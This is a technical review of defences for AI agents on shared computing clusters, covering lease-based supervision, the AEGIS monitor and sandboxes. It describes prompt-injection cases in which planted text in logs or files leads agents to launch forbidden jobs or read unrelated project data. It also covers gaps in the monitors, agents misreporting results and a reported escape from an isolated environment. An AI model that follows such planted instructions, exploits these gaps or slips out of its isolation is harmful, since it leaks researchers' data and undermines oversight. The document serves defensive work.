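The supervisor regularly sends a signed message, called a heartbeat, to a group of coordinator programs. The signing key stays inside a USB security device called an Enclaweder, which also reports whether it has detected tampering. If the heartbeat is valid and the device reports no problem, the coordinators grant a lease, a permission to continue that lasts for a few seconds. The supervisor calculates when the lease ends as

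expiry = time it sent the heartbeat + length of the lease − safety margin

It times the lease on its own clock from the moment of sending, so it gives up the lease before the lease expires on any coordinator.

When a lease runs out, the supervisor pauses the process and resumes it if a new lease arrives. It kills the process if the device reports tampering or the coordinators expel it from the group. A simulation can also request permission from its supervisor before a step it cannot undo, such as overwriting a checkpoint.

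Enclawed uses several coordinators so that an attacker who controls one machine cannot issue leases alone. With *n* coordinators, a decision needs the agreement of

q = n − ⌊(n − 1)/3⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Four coordinators need three votes, so they can continue after one fails. If two fail, they can grant no leases and every process pauses. With only two coordinators, the loss of either one stops everything.

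Metere ran 12 tests on a simulation with 16 processes, including tests in which outsiders or coordinators with valid keys attacked the system. All 12 ended in the outcome Metere had specified beforehand. When two of the four coordinators stopped, all 16 processes paused 3.23 seconds later. They resumed 1.32 seconds after the coordinators restarted, and the simulation finished normally. When one process lost its simulated security device, its supervisor killed it within 54 milliseconds. The rest of the job then stopped because an MPI simulation cannot continue without one of its processes.

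All the coordinators and processes ran on one computer, so these tests do not show how the system behaves across a real cluster network or after it loses a whole machine. Metere says the next step is to run it across many nodes.

A paused simulation would presumably also keep its nodes and use up its time limit, because the scheduler still treats it as an ordinary running job. If two coordinators failed at midnight and nobody noticed, the jobs running at the time could expire before morning.

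The supervisors offer weaker protection against hostile code inside the job. In the default installation they run under the job's own account, so code in the job can disable them. The coordinators would eventually record the missing heartbeats, but the program might keep running. A site can run the supervisors under a separate account, but that requires privileges the default installation was designed to avoid. agent_sandbox is less vulnerable to this problem because the kernel enforces its file restrictions on the compute node, and the job cannot lift them.

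### Start-up time and competition for GPUs

To measure how much time supervision adds, Metere ran the same LAMMPS simulation three times with Enclawed and three times without it. The simulation had 256,000 atoms and used 16 processes. The table gives average times, first on CPU cores and then with all 16 processes sharing one GPU.

| | Without Enclawed | With Enclawed |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, processor cores | 12.49 s | 12.45 s |
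| Whole job, processor cores | 12.6 s | 15.3 s |
| Computation, GPU | 5.07 s | 5.05 s |
| Whole job, GPU | 6.3 s | 9.7 s |

The computation did not slow down measurably. Nearly all the added time, about 3 seconds, came from registering the processes, waiting for their first leases and shutting down. That was 21 per cent of the 12.6-second job and 55 per cent of the 6.3-second GPU job, but it would be less than 0.1 per cent of an hour-long job. A half-hour battery simulation would take about 0.2 per cent longer, while a two-second analysis script would take more than twice as long.

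The security device may become a bottleneck before the processors do. On Metere's machine, it made about 20 signatures a second, and sixteen processes with one heartbeat a second each come close to that rate. When about 28 supervisors renewed their leases together, eight processes paused for roughly a second. A compute node with 64 processes would need four such devices or less frequent heartbeats.

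A larger delay arises when the planner's model and the simulation need the same GPU. In the timing test, the simulation depended on the GPU for its speed. In a separate test, 16 agents shared one language model on that GPU, and requests waited up to 670 seconds for a reply. The software originally timed out after 120 seconds without a response, which ended most of the agents' first turns in one run, so Metere raised the limit to 900 seconds.

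Metere concludes that the model should have its own GPU. On a node with four to eight GPUs, that takes an eighth to a quarter of them away from the simulation. A model too large for one GPU would run as a separate job, and the agents would reach it over the cluster's network. Metere did not measure how much the model and a GPU simulation slow each other down when they run together, so the recommendation is based on how heavily each used the GPU when running alone.

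For the materials request, a dedicated GPU would be wasteful because the planner has little to do while the simulations run. Several projects could share one model server instead. Their agents might then have to wait for each other, but a ten-minute delay matters little for an overnight job, though it matters much more to a researcher typing questions.

### Sixteen agents with four sets of planted instructions

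The test with 16 agents used Gemma 4, a small open model with 8 billion parameters. Each agent had to use LAMMPS to simulate a fluid at a different temperature and report its pressure. The policy allowed agents to launch only LAMMPS, with only one process per launch. Four of the agents also received planted instructions to start a job with 64 processes and another that would archive the home directory.

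Metere ran the group five times, varying the prompts and the introduced faults. The four targeted agents attempted 24 of the planted launches in total. The gate refused all of them and allowed all 108 legitimate launches. In the last of the three runs without introduced faults, three of the four targeted agents followed the planted instructions, so the gate was needed.

These counts are weak evidence of how the gate would perform on a busy cluster. The policy was very narrow and the planted jobs clearly broke it, one by its size and the other by using a scheduler that the policy did not allow. The legitimate launches all ran the same program with one process. A research group that uses ten programs, several queues and many job sizes would need a looser policy, which would allow more harmful jobs. False refusals would probably be more common too. A larger model might follow fewer planted instructions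 or find more ways to carry them out, but the gate would still make the same decision about the same command.

In that same run, every agent kept its lease throughout, including the hijacked agents that had tried to start the planted jobs. A lease confirms that the process belongs to the group and that its security device reports no tampering. It does not show whether the planner is still working for its user. AEGIS, a detection system for shared clusters, addresses that problem.

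### Permitted jobs with wrong results

The 16 agents also made many mistakes without breaking any rule. In the run with the best results, 15 of them simulated the right temperature, but only ten reported a pressure. Only five of those pressures were within 1 per cent of the value in the agent's own output. One agent reported a sum instead of an average, and another gave an unrelated constant.

An earlier prompt described the settings in ordinary sentences but did not give the exact command. In that run, 12 of the 16 agents simulated the default temperature instead of their own, and none reported a correct pressure. The gate allowed all these launches because each was a single-process LAMMPS run, which its policy permits. Metere found the errors only by recalculating the pressures from the simulation output.

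A hijacked agent could cause the same kind of damage on purpose, by changing a parameter or misreporting a result. Enclawed prevents the agent from substituting its own version of the simulation program, provided the site has protected the approved copy. It also stores a fingerprint of each batch script, so an investigator can confirm which script produced a result. But it does not check the input files, the parameters or the agent's final report.

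Metere recommends four further measures where the results matter. The site should fix the input files and parameters itself and run the job under an account the agent cannot use. It should then recalculate every result directly from the program's output and independently verify any number someone will base a decision on.

In the materials request, the researcher should have a fixed script recalculate the conductivity from all two hundred outputs. Checking only the ten best candidates would catch a mistake in how the agent ranked them, but would miss a good compound that it had wrongly discarded. Locking the inputs is harder, because the agent's job includes correcting them after a failure. The researcher could let the agent change numerical settings that help a calculation finish, such as the number of iterations, but not the compound or the temperature.

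## Detecting a hijacked agent on a shared cluster: AEGIS

Suppose a researcher belongs to two projects on one cluster and asks an agent to find out why a job in project A keeps failing. The agent reads the job's error log, which contains a planted instruction, and then opens unpublished data in project B. The cluster allows every step because the researcher's account has permission to read both projects, even though the task didn't require reading project B.

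The hijacked authorized agent threat model, which dates from July 2026, concerns the gap between an account's authority and a task's. The account's authority covers everything its owner may do in every project, while the task's covers only what one request needs. A hijacked agent can exceed the task's authority while staying within the account's, and a cluster ordinarily keeps no record of what the task was.

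The read alone does not show which case has occurred. If the researcher had asked for a comparison of the two projects, opening the same file would have been correct. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that an action may be legitimate or a violation depending on whose instruction led to it, what objective the agent is pursuing and whether the action serves that objective.

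### Why existing controls allow the read

| Control | What it checks | Why project B's data stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Whether the login or token is valid | The agent uses the researcher's valid credentials |
| File permissions | Whether the account or one of its groups may open the file | The researcher is a member of project B |
| Quota | How much computing time or storage the account has used | Reading a few files uses almost none |
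| User isolation | Whether one user can reach another's files and processes | The agent and the researcher are the same user |

Stricter isolation between users does not limit what a hijacked agent can do within its own user's account. At MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, users can share files only through approved project groups, and a data steward approves each member. The network accepts connections only between processes of the same user, unless a project group opts in to sharing. The aim, according to *HPC with Enhanced User Separation*, is for all users to feel as if they had a supercomputer to themselves. But an agent running under a researcher's account has the same access as the researcher, including access to the files of every project group the researcher belongs to.

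Some centres set limits by project, but mainly through written rules. NERSC forbids agents from acting outside a project's approved scope. The mode it recommends for agents on Perlmutter lets an agent write only to one working directory but read anything the user can read. NERSC suggests a container without network access for people who want to run an agent without approval prompts.

Aalto Scientific Computing's *AI Agents on HPC* warns that choosing a project directory may not keep an agent out of the user's home directory. It recommends sandbox settings and gives users rules to copy into their agent's standing instructions, such as never reading credentials and asking before submitting a job. Those rules are only text in the model's context, so a model that follows a planted instruction may ignore them.

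Such an instruction can reach an agent on a cluster through error logs, shared files, tool descriptions, messages from other agents, the output that one stage of a scientific workflow passes to the next, and add-ons. In Harvard's logs, Zheng and colleagues found that 16.3 per cent of the people who used agents ran skills, plugins, tool servers or hook scripts, which bring in outside code or instructions under the user's identity.

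### From a task profile to a response

AEGIS compares what an agent does with what its task should require. Li and colleagues, who built it, call this behavioural attestation. AEGIS first derives a profile of permitted behaviour from the task. For the debugging request, the profile might list project A's files, the programs needed to inspect the job, the model service as the only outside address, and a limit on how much data the agent may send there. AEGIS ties the profile to the agent's Slurm job number so that an attacker cannot substitute a looser profile.

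On the compute node, a probe monitors the agent's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system. The probe uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. It monitors six calls, which open a file, read, write, connect to an address, send data and start a program. A script the agent writes must make the same calls as any other program, so AEGIS does not depend on the agent's account of its actions.

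Every second, a collector on the node assembles a bundle of evidence containing the paths of the files the agent accessed, running totals of the data it read and wrote, and a fingerprint of its process state. The collector signs the bundle and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. In the example, the next bundle after the agent opened project B would contain a path that the profile does not allow.

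The verifier also combines the evidence from all the nodes into a graph of which agents have touched which files and addresses. If one agent writes a file and another reads it within a set period, the verifier raises an alert. This can expose agents that leak data together even when each one's behaviour looks plausible on its own. The verifier records its decisions in a log whose entries are linked by fingerprints, so an investigator can tell if someone has altered the log.

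AEGIS then responds through Slurm according to the severity of the violation.

| Verdict | Response |
|---|---|
| Minor | Limit the job's processor time and memory |
| Moderate | Withdraw the agent's access to shared storage |
| Severe | Suspend the job |
| Critical | End the job and revoke its credentials |

The choice of response matters because the milder ones still allow some harm. Slowing the job would hardly delay a leak of a few hundred bytes. Withdrawing access to storage stops further reads, but the agent may still be able to send what it has already read. Suspending the job stops both reading and sending and can be reversed, so it is a reasonable response when an agent opens another project's data and nobody yet knows why.

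AEGIS relies on a link to a Slurm job, which limits where a site can use it. At Harvard, agents often run on login nodes, outside any job, so AEGIS would have no job number to attach a profile to and no job to suspend. A site could require agents to run inside jobs, as TACC in effect does by keeping them on compute nodes. If the planner runs outside the cluster, as in Diamond Agent, AEGIS could monitor the jobs the planner submits but not the planner.

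### Four attacks on one server

Li and colleagues ran the complete system on one server with 256 processor cores. They staged four kinds of attack three times each, and AEGIS detected the attack in all 12 trials.

| Source of the attack | Median delay before detection | Median data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|
| A shared file | 500.27 ms | 68 bytes |
| Another user on the same machine | 500.13 ms | 50 bytes |
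| A malicious add-on | 500.19 ms | 519 bytes |
| Several agents acting together | 500.19 ms | 503 bytes |

The delays are almost identical because Li and colleagues started each attack halfway between two evidence bundles. They therefore measure the reporting interval rather than the difficulty of the attacks. A violation just after one bundle would wait nearly a full second for the next. Shorter intervals reduce the delay but take more processor time:

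| Interval between bundles | Median delay | Verifier's processor use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 50.2 ms | 0.439% |
| 1 s | 500.2 ms | 0.039% |
| 10 s | 5.00 s | 0.0039% |

The verifier's median processor use stayed below 0.055 per cent across the four attacks at the one-second interval. The detection delay does not include the time Slurm then needs to suspend or end the job.

Little data escaped in these tests, but the amount depends on how fast an attack sends it. At an assumed 100 megabytes per second, a program would send 50 megabytes in half a second. A password can fit in 50 bytes. AEGIS can limit how long a leak lasts, but it does not block the first violation, so it is a poor substitute for keeping credentials and unrelated data out of the agent's reach.

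Lincoln Laboratory's whole-node allocation would remove most opportunities for one user to attack another on the same compute node. Many users still share its login nodes, although the operating system hides each user's processes from the others.

### The cost of watching file calls

The verifier's processor use doesn't include the work the probe adds to each system call. Li and colleagues measured the slowdown with programs that made one kind of call continuously. Opening files took 24.0 per cent longer, reading 28.3 per cent and making network connections 4.04 per cent. These are upper limits, because a real program spends much of its time on other things.

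Agents use the high-overhead calls heavily. For each job submitted, Harvard's agents ran 28 times as many commands for reading and editing files as people did. They also searched directory trees 7.9 times as often per user, and one search can open or inspect thousands of files. But they ran a median of only 3.53 commands a minute, so the probe probably adds no delay during much of an agent's session.

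Tests of a similar monitor give a better idea of the effect on a whole task. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) timed Claude Code on three programming tasks with and without an eBPF monitor. The monitor added 3.4 per cent to the time for studying a code repository, 4.9 per cent for writing code and 0.4 per cent for compiling. They ran each task only three times in each condition, and AgentSight collects different data from AEGIS, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much AEGIS is likely to slow an agent.

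AgentSight also captures the messages between the agent and its model, links them to the system calls that follow, and gives the combined record to a second language model. In one test, an agent told to build a program instead followed planted text and sent a system file to an outside server. The second model classified this as inconsistent with the agent's goal. AEGIS monitors only the actions, so it needs a profile of what the goal allows. But it compares the actions with the profile using fixed rules, whereas AgentSight's final judgement comes from a model whose input includes the attacker's text.

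### Simulated comparisons and scaling

The comparisons with other defences come from a simulation in which Li and colleagues applied each defence to the same four attack traces. They implemented the other defences themselves.

| Defence | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| AEGIS | 4 of 4 |
| Strict sandboxing | 2 of 4 |
| Network leak prevention | 2 of 4 |
| Filesystem auditing | 2 of 4 |
| Analysis of each agent separately | 0 of 4 |

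The sandbox and AEGIS results are not directly comparable. A sandbox would prevent the losses from the attacks it catches, because it stops a forbidden action before it takes effect, while AEGIS reports all four attacks after data has begun to leave. The two methods complement each other, since a sandbox can enforce firm boundaries and AEGIS can monitor for misuse within them.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of AEGIS one at a time. It missed one attack, a different one each time, when it lacked limits on data volume, checks for sensitive files, correlation across agents or signatures of known injections. A profile that listed only permitted paths detected none. This pattern suggests that detecting each simulated attack depended on one particular check. On the real server, a rule about paths helped detect the attack through a shared file, so the simulation does not show that path rules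 are useless.

The signature check, which is off by default, searches tool output and messages between agents for known patterns of injected text. Without it, AEGIS detected only three of the four simulated attacks, so a site that keeps the default settings may not get the full detection rate. Turning the check on helps only with patterns already in its database.

Li and colleagues also simulated larger numbers of agents. With a mixed workload and one bundle a second, the overhead was 1.10 per cent for 10 agents, 3.32 per cent for 100 and 4.01 per cent for 500. For 10 agents, it ranged from 0.33 per cent on jobs that mainly compute to 3.87 per cent on jobs that mainly read and write. The overhead was 5 per cent or more in two of the 16 configurations. Li and colleagues treat these figures as trends. Harvard's cluster has more than 1,740 nodes, and they say that the single central verifier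 is not yet suited to systems with thousands.

### How often AEGIS might raise a false alarm

Li and colleagues tested AEGIS for false alarms by running six legitimate workflows, including a genomics analysis, a model-training pipeline and a collaboration between two agents. They designed one workflow to come close to its limit on outgoing data. AEGIS raised no alerts in 42 actions.

That is encouraging, but the sample is small. If each action independently has a probability *p* of causing a false alarm, the probability of no alarms in 42 actions is (1 − *p*)⁴², which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 6.9 per cent. At the 95 per cent confidence level, the result is therefore compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7 per cent per action. But actions in the same workflow share a profile and are unlikely to be independent. If the six workflows are treated as the sample instead, the result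 is compatible with alarms in up to 39 per cent of workflows.

Even a low false-alarm rate could be troublesome overnight. At Harvard's median of 3.53 commands a minute, an agent would run about 1,700 commands in eight hours. If each command counted as one action, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would produce one or two alarms a night. Keeping the average below one would require a rate below about 0.06 per cent. To establish that with 95 per cent confidence, a test would need to run roughly 5,000 legitimate actions without an alert. A planner that stays inactive while its jobs run would issue far fewer commands.

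The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Limiting a job's processor time for a minute does little damage, but ending a simulation can waste a night's work. A site could start by recording verdicts without acting on them, then allow automatic termination only for the types of violation that have been detected reliably.

Normal collaboration may often cause false alarms. In less than four weeks, 44,073 jobs at Harvard used working directories shared by more than one user's jobs. Files written by one person's agent and read by another's might look like the covert channel that AEGIS is meant to detect. The operator would have to list the authorized exchanges, and a hijacked agent could then misuse any of them.

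### Incomplete profiles and untested attacks

The profile determines what AEGIS can recognise as a violation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if the profile leaves out a resource or sets too loose a limit, AEGIS will miss harmful actions that use that resource or stay within that limit. They say that templates and automatic inference can reduce the work of writing profiles, but that a person must still review the profiles at sites with high security needs.

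Writing a tight profile for debugging is difficult because nobody knows the cause of the failure in advance. Suppose project A's job fails because it uses an outdated library stored in project B. If the profile excludes project B, the agent's correct diagnosis would count as a violation. Allowing all of project B would prevent that alarm but also allow the leak. The profile's reviewer could permit access to the library's directory but not the unpublished data, if the two are stored separately. Task-based permissions have the same problem, as Noyan's tests showed, but a monitor that suspends the job at least gives the researcher a chance to approve an unexpected read.

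Some damage falls outside the profile. A spoiled parameter in project A would break no rule, as with Enclawed's launch gate. Deletion is another weak point, because the six calls AEGIS observes do not include the one that deletes a file. Harvard's agents ran 23,655 forced deletions during the study, most of them presumably legitimate. When agents ran a recursive deletion on a directory named by a variable, the variable was empty 3.5 per cent of the time, which can make the command delete the wrong files. Backups protect against such mistakes better than a monitor that reacts afterwards.

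AEGIS also assumes that the node's kernel, the evidence collector and the scheduler's control system are trustworthy. An attacker with full administrator rights on a node could defeat the monitoring there. A bundle's signature would not help if the collector that signed it had already been compromised.

Li and colleagues chose both the four attacks and the rules for detecting them. Even if the four were a random sample of all possible attacks, AEGIS could detect all of them and still have a true detection rate as low as 47 per cent, at the same confidence level. The three repetitions show that the timing was consistent, but they add little evidence about other attacks. NIST recommends adaptive evaluations of agent hijacking because a system that withstands known attacks may still fail against new ones. It also suggests testing attacks over multiple attempts. An adaptive evaluation of AEGIS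 would give testers the profile and let them revise an attack after each failure.

A separate benchmark could provide such a test. The July 2026 threat model came with a plan for one, TaskBound, but there appear to be no published results yet. *AOBench*, which is already available, tests how well agents handle cluster operations such as scheduling and policy enforcement with the right tools, roles and permissions. It uses simulated tools and fixed snapshots of a cluster, so it can compare agents under the same conditions but cannot measure how quickly a monitor like AEGIS would stop an agent on a live machine.

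## Isolating code the agent writes: Sandlock, containers and virtual machines

The analysis script in the materials request may finish within seconds, which is too fast to rely on a monitor like AEGIS, so it also needs a sandbox. How well a sandbox's limits hold depends on the component that enforces them, which differs among a restricted process, a container, gVisor and a small virtual machine.

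### What separates the script from the host

A process sandbox runs the script as an ordinary program on the host, and the host's kernel checks the script's system calls against rules the sandbox attached at the start. Sandlock and agent_sandbox both work roughly this way. A container, such as one made with Docker or Apptainer, also uses the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let the script escape from either one.

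gVisor gives a container a second kernel. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reproduces much of Linux's behaviour. It answers the script's system calls itself and makes a smaller range of its own calls to the host. The boundary depends first on the Sentry. A script that took it over would still face a filter on the Sentry's calls to the host.

A small virtual machine, or microVM, runs the script on its own complete kernel. The processor's virtualization features keep that kernel out of the host's memory, and a program on the host, a virtual machine monitor such as Firecracker, supplies its disk and network. Kata Containers puts each container in a virtual machine but lets cluster software manage it like any other container. A script that takes over its own kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To escape, it would have to exploit a flaw in the monitor or in the part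 of the host kernel that runs virtual machines.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, measured how much of the host kernel three of these designs use. On one server, they ran a trivial command and a Python script that loads two data-analysis packages, 100 times each, and counted the different kinds of system call that reached the host.

| Design | Kernel that answers the script | Component whose failure would breach the boundary | Kinds of host call (command, script) |
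|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The host's | The host kernel | Not tested |
| Container (runc) | The host's | The host kernel | 57, 62 |
| gVisor | The Sentry | The Sentry | 33, 41 |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | Its own | Firecracker or the host's virtualization code | 13, 13 |

Filters limited gVisor to at most 84 kinds of system call to the host kernel, and Firecracker to at most 55. The container product had no such filter in its default configuration. Allowing fewer kinds of call means a hostile script can reach less of the kernel's code, but the counts don't measure how many flaws that code contains.

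Two other small virtual machines in the study made between 5 and 25 kinds of call, so products of the same design can differ considerably. Some products adopted security fixes without delay, while another was at least 471 days behind, so an operator needs to check the age of the isolation software as well as its design. Andronchik and Lokhmakov considered a single operator running untrusted code on its own machines. They did not test how well the products keep different customers apart, which matters more on a shared cluster.

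In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation got out of an environment meant to isolate them.

### How Sandlock restricts a program

Sandlock's developers, Wang and Zheng, assume that the program in the sandbox may be hostile or have read hostile data. They trust the host kernel, the harness and Sandlock's own supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox. Their threat model excludes flaws in the kernel, attackers who already have administrator rights, leaks through shared hardware, and deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. *Sandlock* recommends a small virtual machine instead for running hostile code from many customers on one machine.

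A login node falls somewhere between a personal workstation and a service that runs code for anonymous customers. Its users are colleagues, but a kernel flaw that let one researcher's script escape its sandbox could expose everyone else on the node.

Sandlock combines three features of the Linux kernel, none of which requires administrator rights:

1. Landlock enforces rules that Sandlock can fix in advance, such as which files the program may read or write, which TCP ports it may contact and which processes it may signal.
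2. A seccomp filter refuses dangerous system calls that Landlock does not cover.
3. Seccomp user notification handles decisions that depend on what the program does at the time. When the program tries to contact a particular host, for example, the kernel pauses the call and passes it to the supervisor. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so the program cannot change the address after the check.

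If the supervisor cannot make a decision safely, it refuses the call. Sandlock also refuses to start on kernels older than Linux 6.12, because it would have to enforce a weaker policy there. agent_sandbox's Landlock backend accepts kernels as old as 5.13, so a cluster with a kernel between those versions might be able to use agent_sandbox but not Sandlock.

A policy lists the files and network destinations the program may use. It can also restrict web requests by method, host and path, and cap memory and the number of processes. The harness can tighten the policy while the program runs, for instance by removing network access once a package has finished installing and its tests begin.

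The memory cap is weaker than the file rules. The supervisor enforces it by adding up the memory the program requests, but this count misses some kinds of growth. Wang and Zheng consider the cap sufficient for buggy code but recommend cgroups, a kernel feature that limits a group of processes directly, for code that may be trying to exhaust the machine.

### Dividing the analysis into two stages

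In its simplest form, the analysis script needs only one sandbox, with no network access. If the researcher also wants to compare the conductivity estimates with published measurements from an online database, a single sandbox would have to give the script access to both the unpublished results and the network. A hostile script could then send the results out.

Sandlock can divide the work between two sandboxes and connect them by a one-way pipe. The policies might look like this:

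| | Download stage | Analysis stage |
|---|---|---|
| Program | A fixed program that the researcher supplies | The script that the agent wrote |
| May read | The list of two hundred compounds | The simulation output and the downloaded measurements |
| May write | Only to the pipe | One results table |
| Network | The database's address | None |

The download stage fetches the measurements and passes them on without interpreting them. The analysis stage reads all the untrusted material, including any text planted in the output files, but cannot contact anyone. The database's operator will still learn which compounds the researcher is interested in.

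If the analysis ran before the download stage and sent it a list of queries, those queries could carry unpublished results out of the cluster. *Sandlock* acknowledges that the kernel controls which files and addresses each stage can reach, but not what one stage writes to the next. Sandlock also enforces whatever division the researcher specifies, including a badly chosen one.

The results table needs a check too, because the planner will read it. Sandlock can capture the script's file changes separately and apply or discard them when the script finishes. The harness could accept the table only if it has two hundred rows, each with a known compound and a number. This check would keep planted sentences away from the planner, but it would not detect a false conductivity value.

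Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of Sandlock's rules. The sandbox blocked reads, writes and connections outside the policy, allowed those within it, and kept one stage out of a directory that another could read. The limits on processes and memory also held. The checks show that the rules take effect, but not how well Sandlock resists a determined attacker. Wang and Zheng ran them on a workstation without a scheduler, so a computing centre would still need to confirm that a confined script cannot submit jobs.

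### Sandlock's start-up and running costs

Wang and Zheng timed Sandlock against Docker and the bare machine on a workstation with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 gigabytes of memory and Linux 6.18. The main runtime test used Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, with 50 clients making 100,000 requests. The approximate figures in the table come from ratios or differences that *Sandlock* reports.

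| | Bare machine | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and finish a trivial command | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 260 ms |
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 57,000 |
| Time within which 99% of Redis requests finish | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | About 1.5 ms |
| Round trip for a small network message | 0.020 ms | 0.055 ms | 0.019 ms |

At 30 commands a minute, Sandlock would add about 0.15 seconds of delay per minute, while starting a new Docker container for each command would add almost 8 seconds. A harness could avoid most of Docker's delay by running many commands in one container, but each command could then be affected by anything earlier commands left behind.

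The Redis test used only rules that the kernel enforces by itself. When the supervisor handles every message, a round trip takes nearly three times as long as on the bare machine, as the last row of the table shows. This would slow a program that exchanges many small messages but hardly affect a download that takes a second. The published tests do not time file access while Sandlock captures changes, so the researcher would have to measure that for a script that opens two hundred files.

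An independent study, Khan's *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (2026), supports the claim that Docker takes a substantial fraction of a second to start. It measured 1,157 milliseconds on a cloud machine with a hard disk and about half that on one with a solid-state drive. Enlarging the container image (the package of files a container starts from) from 5 to 155 megabytes changed the time on the solid-state drive by only 2.5 per cent.

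### Running costs of gVisor and small virtual machines

gVisor's cost depends on what a program does. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes healthcare agents running under gVisor, reports roughly 2 to 5 milliseconds of extra delay when opening a network connection and 20 to 40 per cent of overhead when reading files in sequence. A planner that waits between half a second and three seconds for each reply from its model would barely notice either. The analysis script spends much more of its time reading files. If it took 30 seconds and spent 20 of them reading, gVisor would add 4 to 8 seconds.

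gVisor's *Performance Guide*, written by the project itself, describes the extra memory for each sandbox as small and mostly fixed. Compatibility may be a bigger concern for scientific software, because the Sentry reproduces Linux's interface and may not support everything that a program expects.

Small virtual machines affect performance differently, and can speed up some operations while slowing others. In *ParaCell*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested a Kata-style virtual machine on a server with an AMD EPYC 9654 processor. A basic system call took 96 nanoseconds in the virtual machine and 404 in an ordinary container. The virtual machine's own kernel answered the call, while the container's call went through the host kernel, where the team had switched on protections against processor-based leaks. Programs that jump around a large area of memory ran up to 50 per cent slower in the virtual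 machine, because the processor has to translate each memory address through two sets of tables.

The overhead rises when the host is itself a virtual machine, as it often is on rented cloud computers, because some operations must then also pass through the cloud provider's software. Wu and colleagues compared the Kata-style design with ParaCell, their own system, which does not need the processor's virtualization features. They used agent tasks with fixed scripts so that differences in a model's behaviour could not affect the timing.

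| How the virtual machine receives memory | ParaCell's time compared with Kata-style, on the server itself | The same, inside a rented-style virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pages of 4 kilobytes | 3.7% longer | 24.8% shorter |
| Large pages of 2 megabytes | 6.5% longer | 1% shorter |

Large pages remove nearly all of the Kata-style design's disadvantage, but they can waste memory. In a separate test of Claude Code on software problems, counting memory in large pages instead of standard ones increased the total by an average of 23.3 per cent. The times in the table are partly estimates, because Wu and colleagues measured the tools but assumed, from earlier work, that the model and the agent's start-up took the other 60 per cent of each task.

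A computing centre that runs Kata directly on its own servers would avoid the overhead of nesting. It would still have to decide whether to let ordinary users start virtual machines, a permission Sandlock doesn't need.

Virtual machines can also interfere with a developer's tools. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, compares five products on 23 capability tests. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes passed 19, and the other three passed 12. The tests measured how usable the sandboxes were rather than how well they isolated code, and some of the lower-scoring products were designed for other uses.

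### Access to GPUs

The analysis script can run without a GPU, but the neural network the researcher might ask the agent to train cannot. An ordinary container can use the host's GPU driver directly. gVisor instead puts a component called nvproxy inside the sandbox. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, nvproxy passes a program's requests to NVIDIA's driver on the host, so the program runs without modification. Requests from untrusted code therefore reach the host driver, which becomes part of the isolation boundary.

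A virtual machine can instead take control of a physical GPU, an arrangement called passthrough. *MaLV-OS* (2025) reports that training took an average of 13 per cent longer in a virtual machine with passthrough than directly on the machine. The overhead was higher for recent models on faster GPUs. The tests covered two machines rather than a cluster, so they don't measure the overhead of a 64-GPU run that depends on a fast network between nodes.

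*GPU sandboxes*, published by Northflank, which sells such sandboxes, explains that the Firecracker monitor does not support passthrough but that Kata Containers can be set up to use it. A site could therefore run the small analysis scripts in Firecracker and training code in Kata.

### Prepared sandboxes and their idle cost

Starting the isolation software is often only a small part of the wait. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container whose image was not yet on the machine and loaded three Python packages in it, including pandas and PyTorch. This took 17.4 seconds, including 15.0 to download and unpack the layer that held the packages. Khan's finding that image size hardly matters therefore does not apply when the machine must first download the image.

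Even with the packages on disk, importing one of them took between 1.0 and 2.8 seconds in the faster of two ordinary methods. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a sandbox's memory with the package already loaded, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. Sivaraman and colleagues fitted a simple rule to 50 such snapshots:

restore time = 0.32 s + 0.0031 s × size in megabytes

A 32-megabyte snapshot with NumPy, pandas and two other common packages would suit the analysis script and take about 0.42 seconds. Adding 300 megabytes of packages that the script doesn't use would raise the time to 1.35 seconds. The Readie system keeps several small snapshots and picks the one that minimises the total time to restore it and import any missing packages. It has to predict which packages will be needed later, because agents in 30.8 per cent of the recorded sessions imported new packages after their first step.

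Another approach is to start sandboxes before anyone needs them. In July 2026, Red Hat described how its Agent Sandbox does this. An administrator writes a template and sets how many sandboxes to keep ready in a pool. When a program requests one, the pool releases a running sandbox and starts a replacement. This makes sandboxes available sooner but doesn't strengthen their isolation. Without Kata Containers, the code in them still runs on the host's kernel, and Red Hat recommends adding Kata for AI-generated code.

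*Sandman* (2026) reports what such a pool achieved for a service that grades code during AI training. The median wait for a sandbox fell from 6.2 seconds to 0.12, and between 93 and 96 per cent of requests found one ready. If *h* is the share of requests that find a ready sandbox, the average wait is

*h* × (wait for a ready sandbox) + (1 − *h*) × (wait for a new one)

If *h* is 95 per cent and *Sandman*'s medians are used in place of averages, this gives 0.95 × 0.12 + 0.05 × 6.2, or about 0.42 seconds. That saves roughly 5.8 seconds per request.

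If the planner tried 40 versions of the analysis script in one night, the pool would save just under four minutes. One spare sandbox with two processor cores would reserve 16 core-hours over an eight-hour night, and the time saved is too small to justify that for an overnight job. If fifty researchers with the same workload shared five spare sandboxes, each would reserve 1.6 core-hours and together they would save about 3.2 hours. This assumes their requests are spread out enough for five sandboxes to meet 95 per cent of them.

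In *Sandman*'s own tests, the pool raised reserved processor time to 2.46 times the amount without it, mostly because ready sandboxes sat unused for up to 35 minutes before the service removed them. A replay of the same requests suggested that a five-minute limit would halve the idle time and still leave 94.5 to 97.7 per cent of requests with a ready sandbox. The benefit to training as a whole was less clear. Runs with the pool reached their 24th step 9.4 per cent sooner, but the difference in average time between steps could have been due to chance.

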